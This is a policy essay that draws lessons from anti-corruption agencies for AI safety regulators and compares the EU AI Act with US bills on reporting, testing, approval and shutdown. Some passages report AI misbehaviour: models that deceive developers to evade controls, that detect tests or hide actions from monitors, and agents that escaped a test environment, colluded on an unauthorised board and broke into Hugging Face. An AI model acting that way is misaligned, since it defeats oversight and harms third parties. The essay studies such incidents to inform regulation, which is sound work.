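Slovenia's Commission for the Prevention of Corruption had about 30 staff and no police powers, but it could demand documents and publish its findings. The country's leaders had chosen not to give it more powers because they did not want to upset the balance with the police or suggest that they distrusted the police.

Its first head, Drago Kos, did a lot with these few tools. The commission published opinions on real cases, presented as hypothetical and with the names removed. This avoided trouble under the libel laws, and informed readers still worked out who the people were. Later the commission put all government spending into a public search engine called Supervizor, so that anyone could look up which companies a ministry paid. Kos thought public support was the only real protection for an agency like his. "If the general public does not support you, you're dead," he told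 the researchers whose interviews Kuris used.

In January 2013 Slovenia's anti-corruption commission reported that the prime minister, Janez Janša, and the leader of the opposition, Zoran Janković, had failed to account properly for their assets. The commission's head, Goran Klemenčič, could openly call for both to resign, which a prosecutor with a pending case could hardly have done. Janša's coalition partners withdrew their support, and parliament voted his government out the following month.

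The commission helped to bring down the government, but it was not the only cause. Demonstrations had begun in Maribor in late 2012 over the city's mayor, and people were already angry about the economic crisis. Other people had to remove the government, and they stopped well short of what the commission wanted. Klemenčič and his deputies resigned before the end of 2013 in protest at how little politicians had done about corruption. Janša became prime minister again in 2020, and Janković remained mayor of Ljubljana.

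### Lithuania

Lithuania created its Special Investigation Service, or STT, in 1997. According to the European Commission's *Special Investigation Service (STT)*, the agency became independent in 2000 and answers to the president and parliament. It investigates crimes, but prosecutors take charge of the cases and courts decide them.

On 22 June 2004, days before the second round of a presidential election, STT officers raided the headquarters of four parliamentary parties. They were investigating whether five members of parliament had taken bribes from the chairman of a large business group. Seputyte (2004), in *Corruption scandal, raids cause turmoil*, explains that they needed the parties' accounts because money that a party had entered in its books would not count as a bribe. But three of the four parties supported the same presidential candidate, and many Lithuanians suspected an attempt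 to swing the vote. The Jamestown Foundation's *East Versus West In Lithuania* described STT's director, Valentinas Junokas, as a sympathiser of the president whom the four parties had recently removed from office. Prosecutors concluded that the officers had not meant to influence the election, but the acting president called their inquiry superficial.

Junokas told parliament that he might have picked a different day, but that the law didn't let him interfere with his investigators. Three members of parliament resigned under suspicion. Junokas then asked to leave too, saying he wanted a quieter life. Parliament approved his dismissal about nine months before his term ended (The Baltic Times, *Parliament supports sacking of Junokas*, 2004). Junokas told Kuris's researchers that legislators had also threatened to close STT, but backed down because the United States was paying for a large assistance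 programme there.

STT's cases against senior politicians stalled in the courts. The investigation of the parties' bookkeeping came to nothing, according to 15min's *Despite handcuffed suspects and masked officers, Lithuanian FBI fails to impress* (2013). The next director shifted the agency to prevention and education, which made fewer enemies. In 2012 the courts acquitted even more defendants in STT's cases than before. A former head, Juozas Gaudutis, complained to 15min that prosecutors decide whom to arrest and the public then blames STT. He also conceded that many of STT's cases were petty and rested on hearsay.

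Prosecutors, courts and parliament therefore undid much of STT's work, but the agency made this easier for them. It raided political parties in the last week of a campaign, and it had no strong allies in the press or civil society when politicians retaliated. It has since become somewhat bolder again. STT (2025) claims that the share of defendants convicted in its cases rose in 2024, and in April and May 2026 it announced suspicions or charges against several members of parliament.

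### Are strong powers worth having?

In 2015 Gabriel Kuris drew on the experience of dozens of anti-corruption agencies to argue that law-enforcement powers matter less than an agency's independence, leaders who want it to succeed (the literature calls this "political will") and partner institutions that do their jobs. He distinguished watchdog agencies, which take testimony, demand documents, hold hearings and publish reports, from guard dog agencies, which also have law-enforcement powers such as search, arrest or prosecution. Most agencies fall somewhere between the two. Campaigners often call a weak agency "toothless" and demand one with the power to arrest people, which Kuris argued is usually the wrong demand.

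Kuris listed six drawbacks of guard dogs:

1. They cost a lot. The KPK had more than 800 staff, against the 30 or so in Slovenia.
2. The public expects too much of them. The KPK's first chairman complained that when he caught a governor people asked for a general, then for a minister, then for the president.
3. The law ties their hands. They may need a warrant for a search, and they often can't discuss a case in public while the suspect denounces them on television.
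4. Criminal law narrows what they look for. A court convicts a person for a particular act, so investigators prefer cases they can prove and may neglect a badly designed system that invites corruption.
5. Politicians have more reason to capture them or destroy them. A government can use a guard dog against its opponents, and anyone who might go to prison will fight back.
6. They get on badly with other public bodies. The police and prosecutors resent a rival, and officials hesitate to ask for advice from people who might arrest them.

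A watchdog avoids much of this, but somebody else has to act on everything it finds. Kuris accepted that a guard dog can achieve lasting results where courts are reliable and the agency is protected from politicians, and he did not claim that a watchdog is the better choice everywhere.

ICAC is a hard case for his argument. It was expensive, and the police turned against it within four years, so at least two of the drawbacks applied. But it is difficult to see how a watchdog could have done the job. The police were the suspects in many of ICAC's cases, and an agency without its own power of arrest would have had to hand its evidence to them. An agency that cannot trust its usual partners needs enough power to act without them. Indonesia followed the same reasoning when it created the KPK, because Indonesians had little faith in their ordinary police and prosecutors.

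The KPK's record supports both sides. Its phone taps and control over prosecutions produced the convictions. When parliament wanted to weaken the commission in 2019, phone taps were among the first powers it restricted, presumably because they had made a difference. Yet these powers did not protect the commission, and the fear they caused probably shortened the period in which it was most effective. This suggests that strong powers help an agency get results while it has protection, but also increase the protection it needs. The cases support this narrower claim better than they support Kuris's.

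Other researchers rate powers more highly than Kuris does. Jenkins and colleagues cite Jon Quah, who studied 42 agencies in the Asia-Pacific region and found that those with robust mandates to investigate and enforce tended to reduce corruption much more than watchdogs did. But governments that want less corruption are also more likely to grant strong powers, so the reduction may be due to the government's intentions rather than the agency's powers. Kuris's own explanation has a similar weakness, because a researcher who already knows that an agency succeeded can easily conclude that its leaders had political will. Schulz complains that studies of these agencies constantly name political will as the cause of success but have not explained why some governments have it and most do not.

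Kuris's eight agencies provide better evidence on what provokes retaliation. Reports about whole offices or systems often produced important findings without a counterattack. Actions that named a guilty person and carried a legal penalty provoked the fiercest response, even when the penalty was only a fine. Preventive work and public education provoked very little. If AI developers react the same way, a safety agency could publish comparisons of safety practices across the industry for years without much trouble, and would meet serious opposition only when it first tried to penalise somebody.

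### When independence becomes isolation

GI ACE, a research programme on corruption, studied anti-corruption agencies in Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. It found that independence, which nearly everyone who writes about such agencies recommends, had become a major obstacle to their work.

Donors in the 1990s worried that ordinary government departments would make the new anti-corruption agencies inefficient too, so designers minimized the agencies' contact with the police and the justice ministry. The agencies paid better than the rest of the civil service and recruited university graduates. Many police officers had no degree and could not apply, so the agencies were short of people who knew how to handle evidence, at least in the early years. The agencies and the police then investigated the same matters separately. In Malawi, they still tend not to share evidence in the early stages, and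 GI ACE reports that such overlaps often weaken the cases that reach court.

Anti-corruption agencies that were separate from the police still depended on prosecutors and presidents. In Malawi and Tanzania, the agency needs the consent of the director of public prosecutions before it can take a case to court. Presidents appoint the agencies' heads and can dismiss them, and very few directors of Malawi's bureau have served a full term. Separation therefore made these agencies independent of the police, whose help they needed, but left them dependent on the politicians they were supposed to investigate.

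GI ACE recommends joint task forces with the police and prosecutors, and stronger rules on appointing and dismissing directors. The two proposals are compatible, because a director can be hard to dismiss and still share an office, evidence and staff with prosecutors. Presidents in the African cases could dismiss directors, so none of those countries had fully tried formal independence, and their experience is not an argument against it.

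### What happens across many countries

Case histories are a poor guide to how often agencies succeed, because people write about the interesting ones. In a prize-winning master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Schulz compared 172 countries between 1996 and 2012. During those years, 118 countries founded an anti-corruption agency. He measured corruption with the World Bank's Control of Corruption indicator, which combines the perceptions of experts, businesses and citizens into a score from −2.5 (most corrupt) to 2.5 (least corrupt).

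He used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in countries that founded an agency with the change over the same years in countries that had none:

effect = (after − before, with a new agency) − (after − before, without one)

In a hypothetical example, the average score rises by 0.10 in countries with a new agency and by 0.07 in the others. The estimated effect of the agencies is the difference, 0.03, because 0.07 of the rise is taken to be improvement that would have happened anyway. Comparing each country with its own past removes lasting differences between countries, such as culture or size. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agencies.

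Schulz expected agencies to work where a few groups hold most of the power, because rulers there feel secure enough to want disciplined officials. He had no direct measure of this, so he split developing countries by whether their economies grew faster or slower than those of rich countries. The table gives his estimates after allowing for trade, aid, foreign investment, natural resources and regime type.

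| Group of countries | Estimated change in the score from founding an agency |
|---|---|
| All countries together | +0.012 |
| Fast-growing developing countries | +0.041 |
| Slow-growing developing countries | +0.002 |
| High-income countries | −0.063 |

Across all countries, the estimate is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Schulz thinks the gain in fast-growing countries is real and tentatively supports his theory. Even if he is right, the gain of 0.041 is less than a hundredth of the scale.

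There are good reasons to doubt that the 0.041-point gain in fast-growing countries is real. Schulz's statistical test shows that these countries did better than rich countries by 0.104 points, but it doesn't show that their own gain differs from zero. The figure for rich countries is also unreliable. When Schulz tested his method by pretending that every agency had opened five years earlier, before it could have had any effect, rich countries still showed a significant decline. The same check gave a coefficient for fast-growing countries about twice as large as the real one, and he could dismiss it only because its margin of error was so wide. Missing data also reduced the sample for the main estimates to 127 countries.

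Schulz's proxy for concentrated power is another problem. Businesses may perceive a booming country as less corrupt than it is, so growth itself could improve the score. Schulz acknowledges most of the problems with his data and calls the findings "far from robust".

A later, peer-reviewed study by Alina Mungiu-Pippidi and Ramin Dadasov (2017) had a similar average result. They used ratings made for investors to compare corruption risk in 99 countries in the ten years before and after each founded its agency, and found no significant improvement, as Jenkins and colleagues report. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that agencies are unlikely to work where the rule of law is poor and the judiciary weak. They also cite research on 78 countries by van Aaken and others, who found that perceived corruption was lower where prosecutors were independent of the government in practice. This correlation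 may partly arise because cleaner governments leave their prosecutors alone.

This evidence suggests that founding an anti-corruption agency does not noticeably reduce corruption in the average country. Some agencies may still work very well, because an average effect near zero can include a few successes among many agencies that governments never meant to work.

### Why nobody knows how well they work

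People hide bribes, so researchers mostly measure perceptions of corruption. A successful agency can worsen those perceptions. If it arrests ten ministers in a year, newspaper readers may conclude that the government is more corrupt than they had thought, and the country's perception score may worsen even as actual corruption falls. Perceptions also change slowly. Governments usually create an agency alongside new laws and other reforms, and nobody has managed to separate its effects from theirs.

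Conviction counts don't depend on perceptions, but they have other problems. In *Specialised anti-corruption institutions*, Schütte calls conviction rates a crude yardstick. She would also consider how serious the offences were, how long the sentences were, and whether the agency convicts senior members of the government or only the government's opponents. The KPK's near-perfect conviction record would look less impressive on some of these measures because of the cases it avoided.

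The successes may also be a selected group. Hong Kong and Singapore did most to give these agencies their good name, but Schulz had to exclude every country whose agency opened before 1997, including these two, because he had no earlier scores to compare. His study therefore can't confirm their success or cast doubt on it. The eight agencies in Kuris had all survived for at least ten years, and agencies that governments closed sooner might have followed the same advice about allies and internal rules.

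Findings about an agency also depend on when it is studied. A researcher looking at Indonesia's agency in 2010 would have described a triumph, but by 2021 would have described a decline. Schütte argues that agencies go through cycles, and that researchers who declare them all a failure ignore this. Brazil's audit lottery produced more convincing numbers than any of these comparisons, but researchers probably can't study national agencies the same way, because governments are unlikely to create them by lottery.

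### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Anti-corruption agencies investigate public officials, who may control the agencies' budgets or be friends with the people who do. AI safety bodies oversee companies, and a minister will not go to prison because a developer skipped a test, so ministers have less personal reason to wreck the agency. That should make an AI safety body easier to protect than Indonesia's KPK was.

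But governments have other reasons to go easy on developers. They want the investment, they buy the models, and they don't want to fall behind other countries. Unlike a corrupt official, a developer can also keep a model out of a country whose rules it dislikes, or stop cooperating with a testing institute that depends on its consent. Attacks on an AI safety body may look more like the quiet changes of remit that Britain and the United States made in 2025 than like the arrest of the KPK's commissioners.

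AI safety agencies may also find it harder to win public support. Indonesians and Ukrainians protested to defend agencies that caught people stealing from them. Theft is easy to understand, but a finding that a model gave dangerous answers in 4% of trials is unlikely to bring people out to protest. Foreign pressure helped in Ukraine, and by Junokas's account in Lithuania, because both governments needed something from abroad. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, is much less exposed to such pressure.

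A deeper difference is that an anti-corruption investigator normally starts from something that has already happened, such as a payment, and has years to prove it. The country survives the delay and may even recover the money. Severe harm from AI could come before anyone can prove that the developer was careless, or even that the model was dangerous. An AI safety body may therefore have to act on a worrying test result that experts interpret differently. Anti-corruption agencies rarely have the power to stop something because of a risk, so their history offers little guidance on how such a power would fare in court or in politics. Drug regulators and aviation authorities are better models for designing it.

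The last difference is that AI developers know far more about their own models than any outsider does, whereas a trained corruption investigator can read a bank statement or listen to a phone tap about as well as the suspect can. Developers also own the computers and records that an outsider would need to catch up. Slovenia's commission could publish government spending because the state already held the data, but an AI safety body has to get its data from the companies. Anti-corruption agencies in Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania kept their distance from the police and lost access to people who knew how to build a case. The knowledge gap makes their experience more worrying for AI than for corruption, because an AI safety body that hires nobody from the industry, in order to stay independent of it, could be unable to understand its own evidence.

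## What the body may inspect and what it may order

AI developers hold most of the evidence, so how much a safety agency can find out depends on its legal powers. These range from requiring a developer to register its name and address to shutting down its models. As the powers become more intrusive, developers have more reason to resist them, and the agency needs better evidence to use them.

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest powers over frontier models in force in the West. The US government has only a voluntary scheme, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. Three bills in the House of Representatives would go further:

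- The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, grew out of the draft they published in June. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security.
- The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government computers, review models before release.

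None of the bills had become law by late November, and any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

The FRONTIER Act is also changing. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November but had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The reported change concerns which state laws would remain in force. The details below come from the July text, which is still the only full account of what the federal body could inspect and order.

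### Registration

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company counts as a large frontier developer if it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Such a company could not develop or run a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, without filing a statement and paying a fee. The statement gives the company's names, offices and contacts, and, if the company is private, the owners of 5% or more. It does not have to list any models, so the government would not learn from it what the company is training.

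The AI Act instead bases the duty to notify on the model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's training reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Companies usually plan their computing long before a training run ends, so the Commission can receive the notice in time to ask questions before training is complete.

Both systems can miss a dangerous model that took less computation than the threshold, but the Commission can designate such a model anyway. The American under secretary could only raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to lower them if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion.

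### Incident reports

Incident reports are a cheap source of evidence for an agency because the developer does the first investigation. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the under secretary, starting when it has good reason to believe that one has happened. If people are in immediate danger, it must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

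- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to bring out that behaviour

California's law, already in force, is narrower. It counts loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, and the developer normally has 15 days to report it. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the deadlines for these reports at two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

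Even under a reporting duty, a developer won't report an incident that it doesn't notice or decides doesn't count. The FRONTIER Act would open the reporting channel to the public, so an employee who disagrees with the developer could report the incident, but the July text does not protect that employee from dismissal. Obernolte's separate bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in committee since May 2025.

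The agency also needs people to read the reports it receives. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives the under secretary many duties, including reviewing every developer's report and licensing private assessors, but says little about the office itself.

### Demands for documents

The European Commission can ask a developer for technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying, even if there has been no incident. The Commission has to state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and it can fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

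The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security compel testimony and documents by subpoena. The FRONTIER Act grants no subpoena power, but it would require developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the under secretary regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The largest developers would also have to let the under secretary see the reports of their licensed private assessors and the evidence behind them. The government would therefore mostly see what the bill lists or what an assessor chose to collect.

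Even a subpoena works only if the agency knows what to ask for. The developer discussed earlier, which released a model with half of its biological weapons tests unfinished, could truthfully answer a request for "the safety evaluation" with a report on the tests it completed. An official would need to ask for the test plan and the raw logs, and know enough about testing to see what is missing.

### Testing the model

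Britain's institute and CAISI test models only with the developer's consent. The June order takes the same approach. According to MeriTalk, agencies are to set up a scheme in which developers can let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with a group of "trusted partners". Under the order, agencies cannot use the scheme to require licences. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the order also creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which industry takes part voluntarily.

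The framework applies only to models that reach a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. A model that is exceptionally good at biology but ordinary at hacking could therefore fall outside it. The developer can also refuse.

In the EU, a developer that refuses to let the European Commission evaluate its model risks a fine. The Commission can evaluate a model when documents leave it unsure whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

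The Commission's thin public record since August is weak evidence about whether these powers work, because a developer may change its practices after private talks with officials, which the act provides for before a formal request or order. Because these talks are private, outsiders can't tell whether the office is getting results or doing little.

A compulsory test can still mislead. Some models can detect when they are being tested, as Rost notes, and a developer can give testers a different version from the one it later sells. A month is probably enough to run tests the agency has already prepared, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

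### Inspection on site

Inspectors in a developer's offices could read logs that the company had not selected for them, question the engineers who ran a test, and check that a model the company says it has shut down is really off. The bills and laws offer little of this. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models give the Commission access to the model but no express right to enter premises. The FRONTIER Act gives access to staff and systems to private auditors and assessors, but not to government inspectors. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions on-site inspection only as one way to check that a company has obeyed an emergency order.

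Two AI developers have offered to let outside evaluators see more than the government could under any of the three bills. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made a similar commitment (New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). But the companies can end the arrangement when they like, and the evaluators can't penalise anyone.

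The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear power plants to host its inspectors permanently, and normally moves each inspector after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An AI safety body could do the same, since there are only a few frontier developers, but it would be harder to do well. A nuclear inspector can check a valve against a manual, whereas much of what matters at an AI company is hard to find in enormous logs and changes every few weeks.

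### Corrective orders and fines

A corrective order requires a developer to fix a problem while its model stays in use. The European Commission can order a developer to meet its duties under the act, or to reduce a risk when the Commission's evaluation has given serious and well-supported grounds for concern. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. This avoids a dispute over the remedy, but it lets the developer propose one, and the developer knows much better than the Commission which remedies are cheap and which would work.

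Under the FRONTIER Act, a private assessor can recommend changes to one of the largest developers, but nothing in the July text plainly obliges the developer to make them. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on the answer. The attorney general can ask a court to make a company follow its own safety framework, but that doesn't help if the framework itself is inadequate. The under secretary might close this gap by regulation, since the bill requires her to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes her power to make rules as "narrow", and a developer's lawyers would quote that to challenge such a rule. Without one, the government would have few options between a recommendation and an emergency order.

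Many of the proposed American fines increase with each day of a violation. The FRONTIER Act would charge up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting and transparency rules. In the earlier example of the unfinished tests, the fine had to reach about $1.04 billion to outweigh a gain of $50 million. At $1 million a day, that would take nearly three years.

Daily fines work better against a company that openly defies an order. Detection is almost certain, so a much smaller total fine is enough. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, ten times its ordinary maximum.

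### Approval before release

Approval regulation requires the developer to satisfy the government before releasing a model, whereas all the powers described so far let it release the model first and argue about it afterwards.

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes an expert agency that would sort algorithms by their complexity and danger. Most would face light rules or none, but the most dangerous would need approval before anyone could sell them. Tutt compares complex algorithms to drugs, whose effects are hard to predict or explain even for the people who make them. Lawsuits come after the harm, and victims may not be able to show which algorithm hurt them or who is to blame. Requiring approval also gives developers a strong reason to produce good evidence of safety, because they can't sell the algorithm until they do.

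Of the three bills, the American AI Security Act comes closest to this. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced it on 10 November. Before first releasing a powerful model, or releasing it again after a substantial change, a developer would give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. MeriTalk reports that the developer could go ahead with the release if the government missed its deadline.

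That default protects developers from an agency that delays its decisions, but cutting the reviewers' budget could then let models through unexamined. Deadlines can also do harm when reviewers meet them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the pattern is real, reviewers under time pressure approve products they would otherwise have examined for longer.

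An earlier Senate bill is stricter. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley sponsored, would put a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing advanced systems without complying, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further still and ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

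Daniel Carpenter, who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, is cautious about copying it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that approval regulation, applied simply, fits frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

1. It is hard to define the product. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers update models, and customers connect them to new tools.
2. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. A drug trial counts how many patients fall ill, and there is no comparable trial for a disaster that has never happened.
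3. The risks can spread beyond the people who use the product.
4. Many different actors build, adapt and run an AI system, so it is unclear who should apply for approval and for what.

They do not conclude that approval can never work. Better tests and experience with lighter rules could make it more practical.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the tests and the probabilities. Take again a one in a thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. A review delays the release at a cost of $50 million and catches a dangerous model with probability t. The review is worth its cost if

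t × $100 million > $50 million

so it has to catch at least half of the dangerous models. If the chance of disaster is one in a hundred instead, catching 5% is enough. If it is one in a hundred thousand, even a perfect review costs more than it saves. Experts disagree about this probability by at least that much, and models that recognise a test push t down. The $50 million may also overstate the cost to society, because part of what a late developer loses goes to its competitors.

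The case for approval is strongest where nobody can undo a release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later order will get them back. A model that runs only on the developer's servers can be switched off, so for those models the government can rely more on powers it uses after release. Requiring approval only for publishing the weights of very capable models would also avoid part of the first problem, since the published file doesn't change.

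### Emergency shutdown

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An order could cover the model's development and internal use as well as its release.

The secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning if there is no time to give one. This order lasts at most 45 days, and the developer can ask for a quick hearing. The secretary must then make a written finding to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new finding. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to ten years.

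The AI Kill Switch Act relies more on preparation, requiring companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down. After an order, they would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators would need. The Act would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before.

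Its emergency power applies only after Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. A convincing warning that one is about to occur would not be enough. The definition makes this limit less strict, because it includes a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, which may happen before anyone gets hurt.

The federal government has already blocked models without either bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily stop access to new Anthropic models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would get deadlines and written reasons, and the government could no longer restrict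 models on those grounds using laws written for other purposes.

A shutdown order can fail for practical reasons too. It does little about weights that people have already downloaded. If hospitals or power companies depend on the model, shutting it down may itself be dangerous, and an official who expects serious disruption may wait too long to give the order. The Kill Switch bill requires officials to consider the dangers of a shutdown when they write the rules.

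The table compares the main powers that carry a deadline or a penalty.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification (in force) | Model reaches 10^25 operations | 2 weeks | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, incident report (in force) | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Same as for notification |
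| California, incident report (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| June 2026 order (voluntary) | Model meets a classified cyber threshold | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | None |
| FRONTIER Act, registration (bill) | Company becomes a large frontier developer | 90 days, or a year after the law passes if that is later | $10,000 a day |
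| FRONTIER Act, incident report (bill) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Date set in the order | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | First release or substantial change | 30-day review, plus 30 if extended | Release generally waits for NSA recommendations |
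| AI Kill Switch Act, incident report (bill) | Covered incident outside structured testing | 15 days | Up to $2 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order (bill) | Homeland Security determines that a covered incident occurred | As soon as practicable for the follow-up steps | Up to $20 million a day |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Two of them got out of the test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI* (2026)). They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

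OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage, both from August 2026, give the order of events. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, at least four days after Hugging Face knew about the break-in. It told the public the next day.

The details emerged later, on 26 August, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

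A 72-hour reporting rule would have made almost no difference to the timing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would probably have started on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, and ended on 23 July, by which time OpenAI had already gone public. The other deadlines are longer. The report could still have given the government information that OpenAI kept out of its announcement.

The incident would probably have counted under the FRONTIER Act. The July text doesn't define "loss of control", but *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The post is not by a lawyer, but the bill's wording supports this reading. The bill exempts deception during tests designed to elicit it and has no such exemption for loss of control, so a court could reasonably infer that Congress meant to include loss of control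 during tests. California's rule probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and OpenAI said that the break-in happened during an internal evaluation. Homeland Security could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the exemption might still apply. The bill may also not apply because the incident involved an unreleased model, and it covers companies only for systems that they offer to others. The sponsors could fix the testing exemption by ending it as soon as a model affects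 anything outside the test.

Approval before release would not have helped either, since the harm happened before release. Compulsory reviews might even lead developers to run more dangerous tests, because they would need the results. This seriously weakens the comparison with drugs, because a drug trial mainly puts its volunteers at risk, whereas an AI model being tested can break into another company's systems.

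Two other powers look more useful. The first is to demand documents. On 16 July an agency with this power might have asked every frontier developer whether its systems had contacted Hugging Face that week. With only a few companies to ask, it could have found the source before 20 July. The second is to set rules for the tests themselves, such as cutting them off from the internet and raising an alarm when an agent connects to anything outside. An on-site inspector could have checked such alarms in advance, but without them might have missed the attack, just as OpenAI's own staff did. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam has been pushing to add language on containment to the bill.

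### Secret findings

An AI safety agency can't publish everything it learns, because a report explaining exactly how a model helped design a pathogen would also tell readers how to do it. But if it keeps its findings secret, customers and investors can't punish the developer, and outside scientists can't catch the agency's mistakes.

The June order relies heavily on secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. No outsider has the access needed to notice an error. The order also gives no criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to models, so a company that is refused can't tell why. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish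 criteria for partners.

These research centres have secure buildings and take no money from developers, which makes them better placed than most private testers. But many of them depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the companies.

Trade secrets are the other main reason to withhold findings. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would first decide what to black out in their public reports. They would have to describe and justify each redaction and give the under secretary a full copy. For the assessments of the largest developers, federal or state officials could ask the under secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad, but journalists and researchers could not. The public would learn about incidents only from an annual report, starting by January 2028, that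 combines them and removes the names. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

Slovenia's anti-corruption commission dealt with a similar problem by publishing real cases without names. That could work for AI, but readers would often guess the company because there are so few. A better compromise might be to publish the type of failure, the model and whether the developer has fixed the problem, but withhold how to trigger it. Security researchers already do much the same when they announce a software flaw but withhold the details until users have installed the fix.

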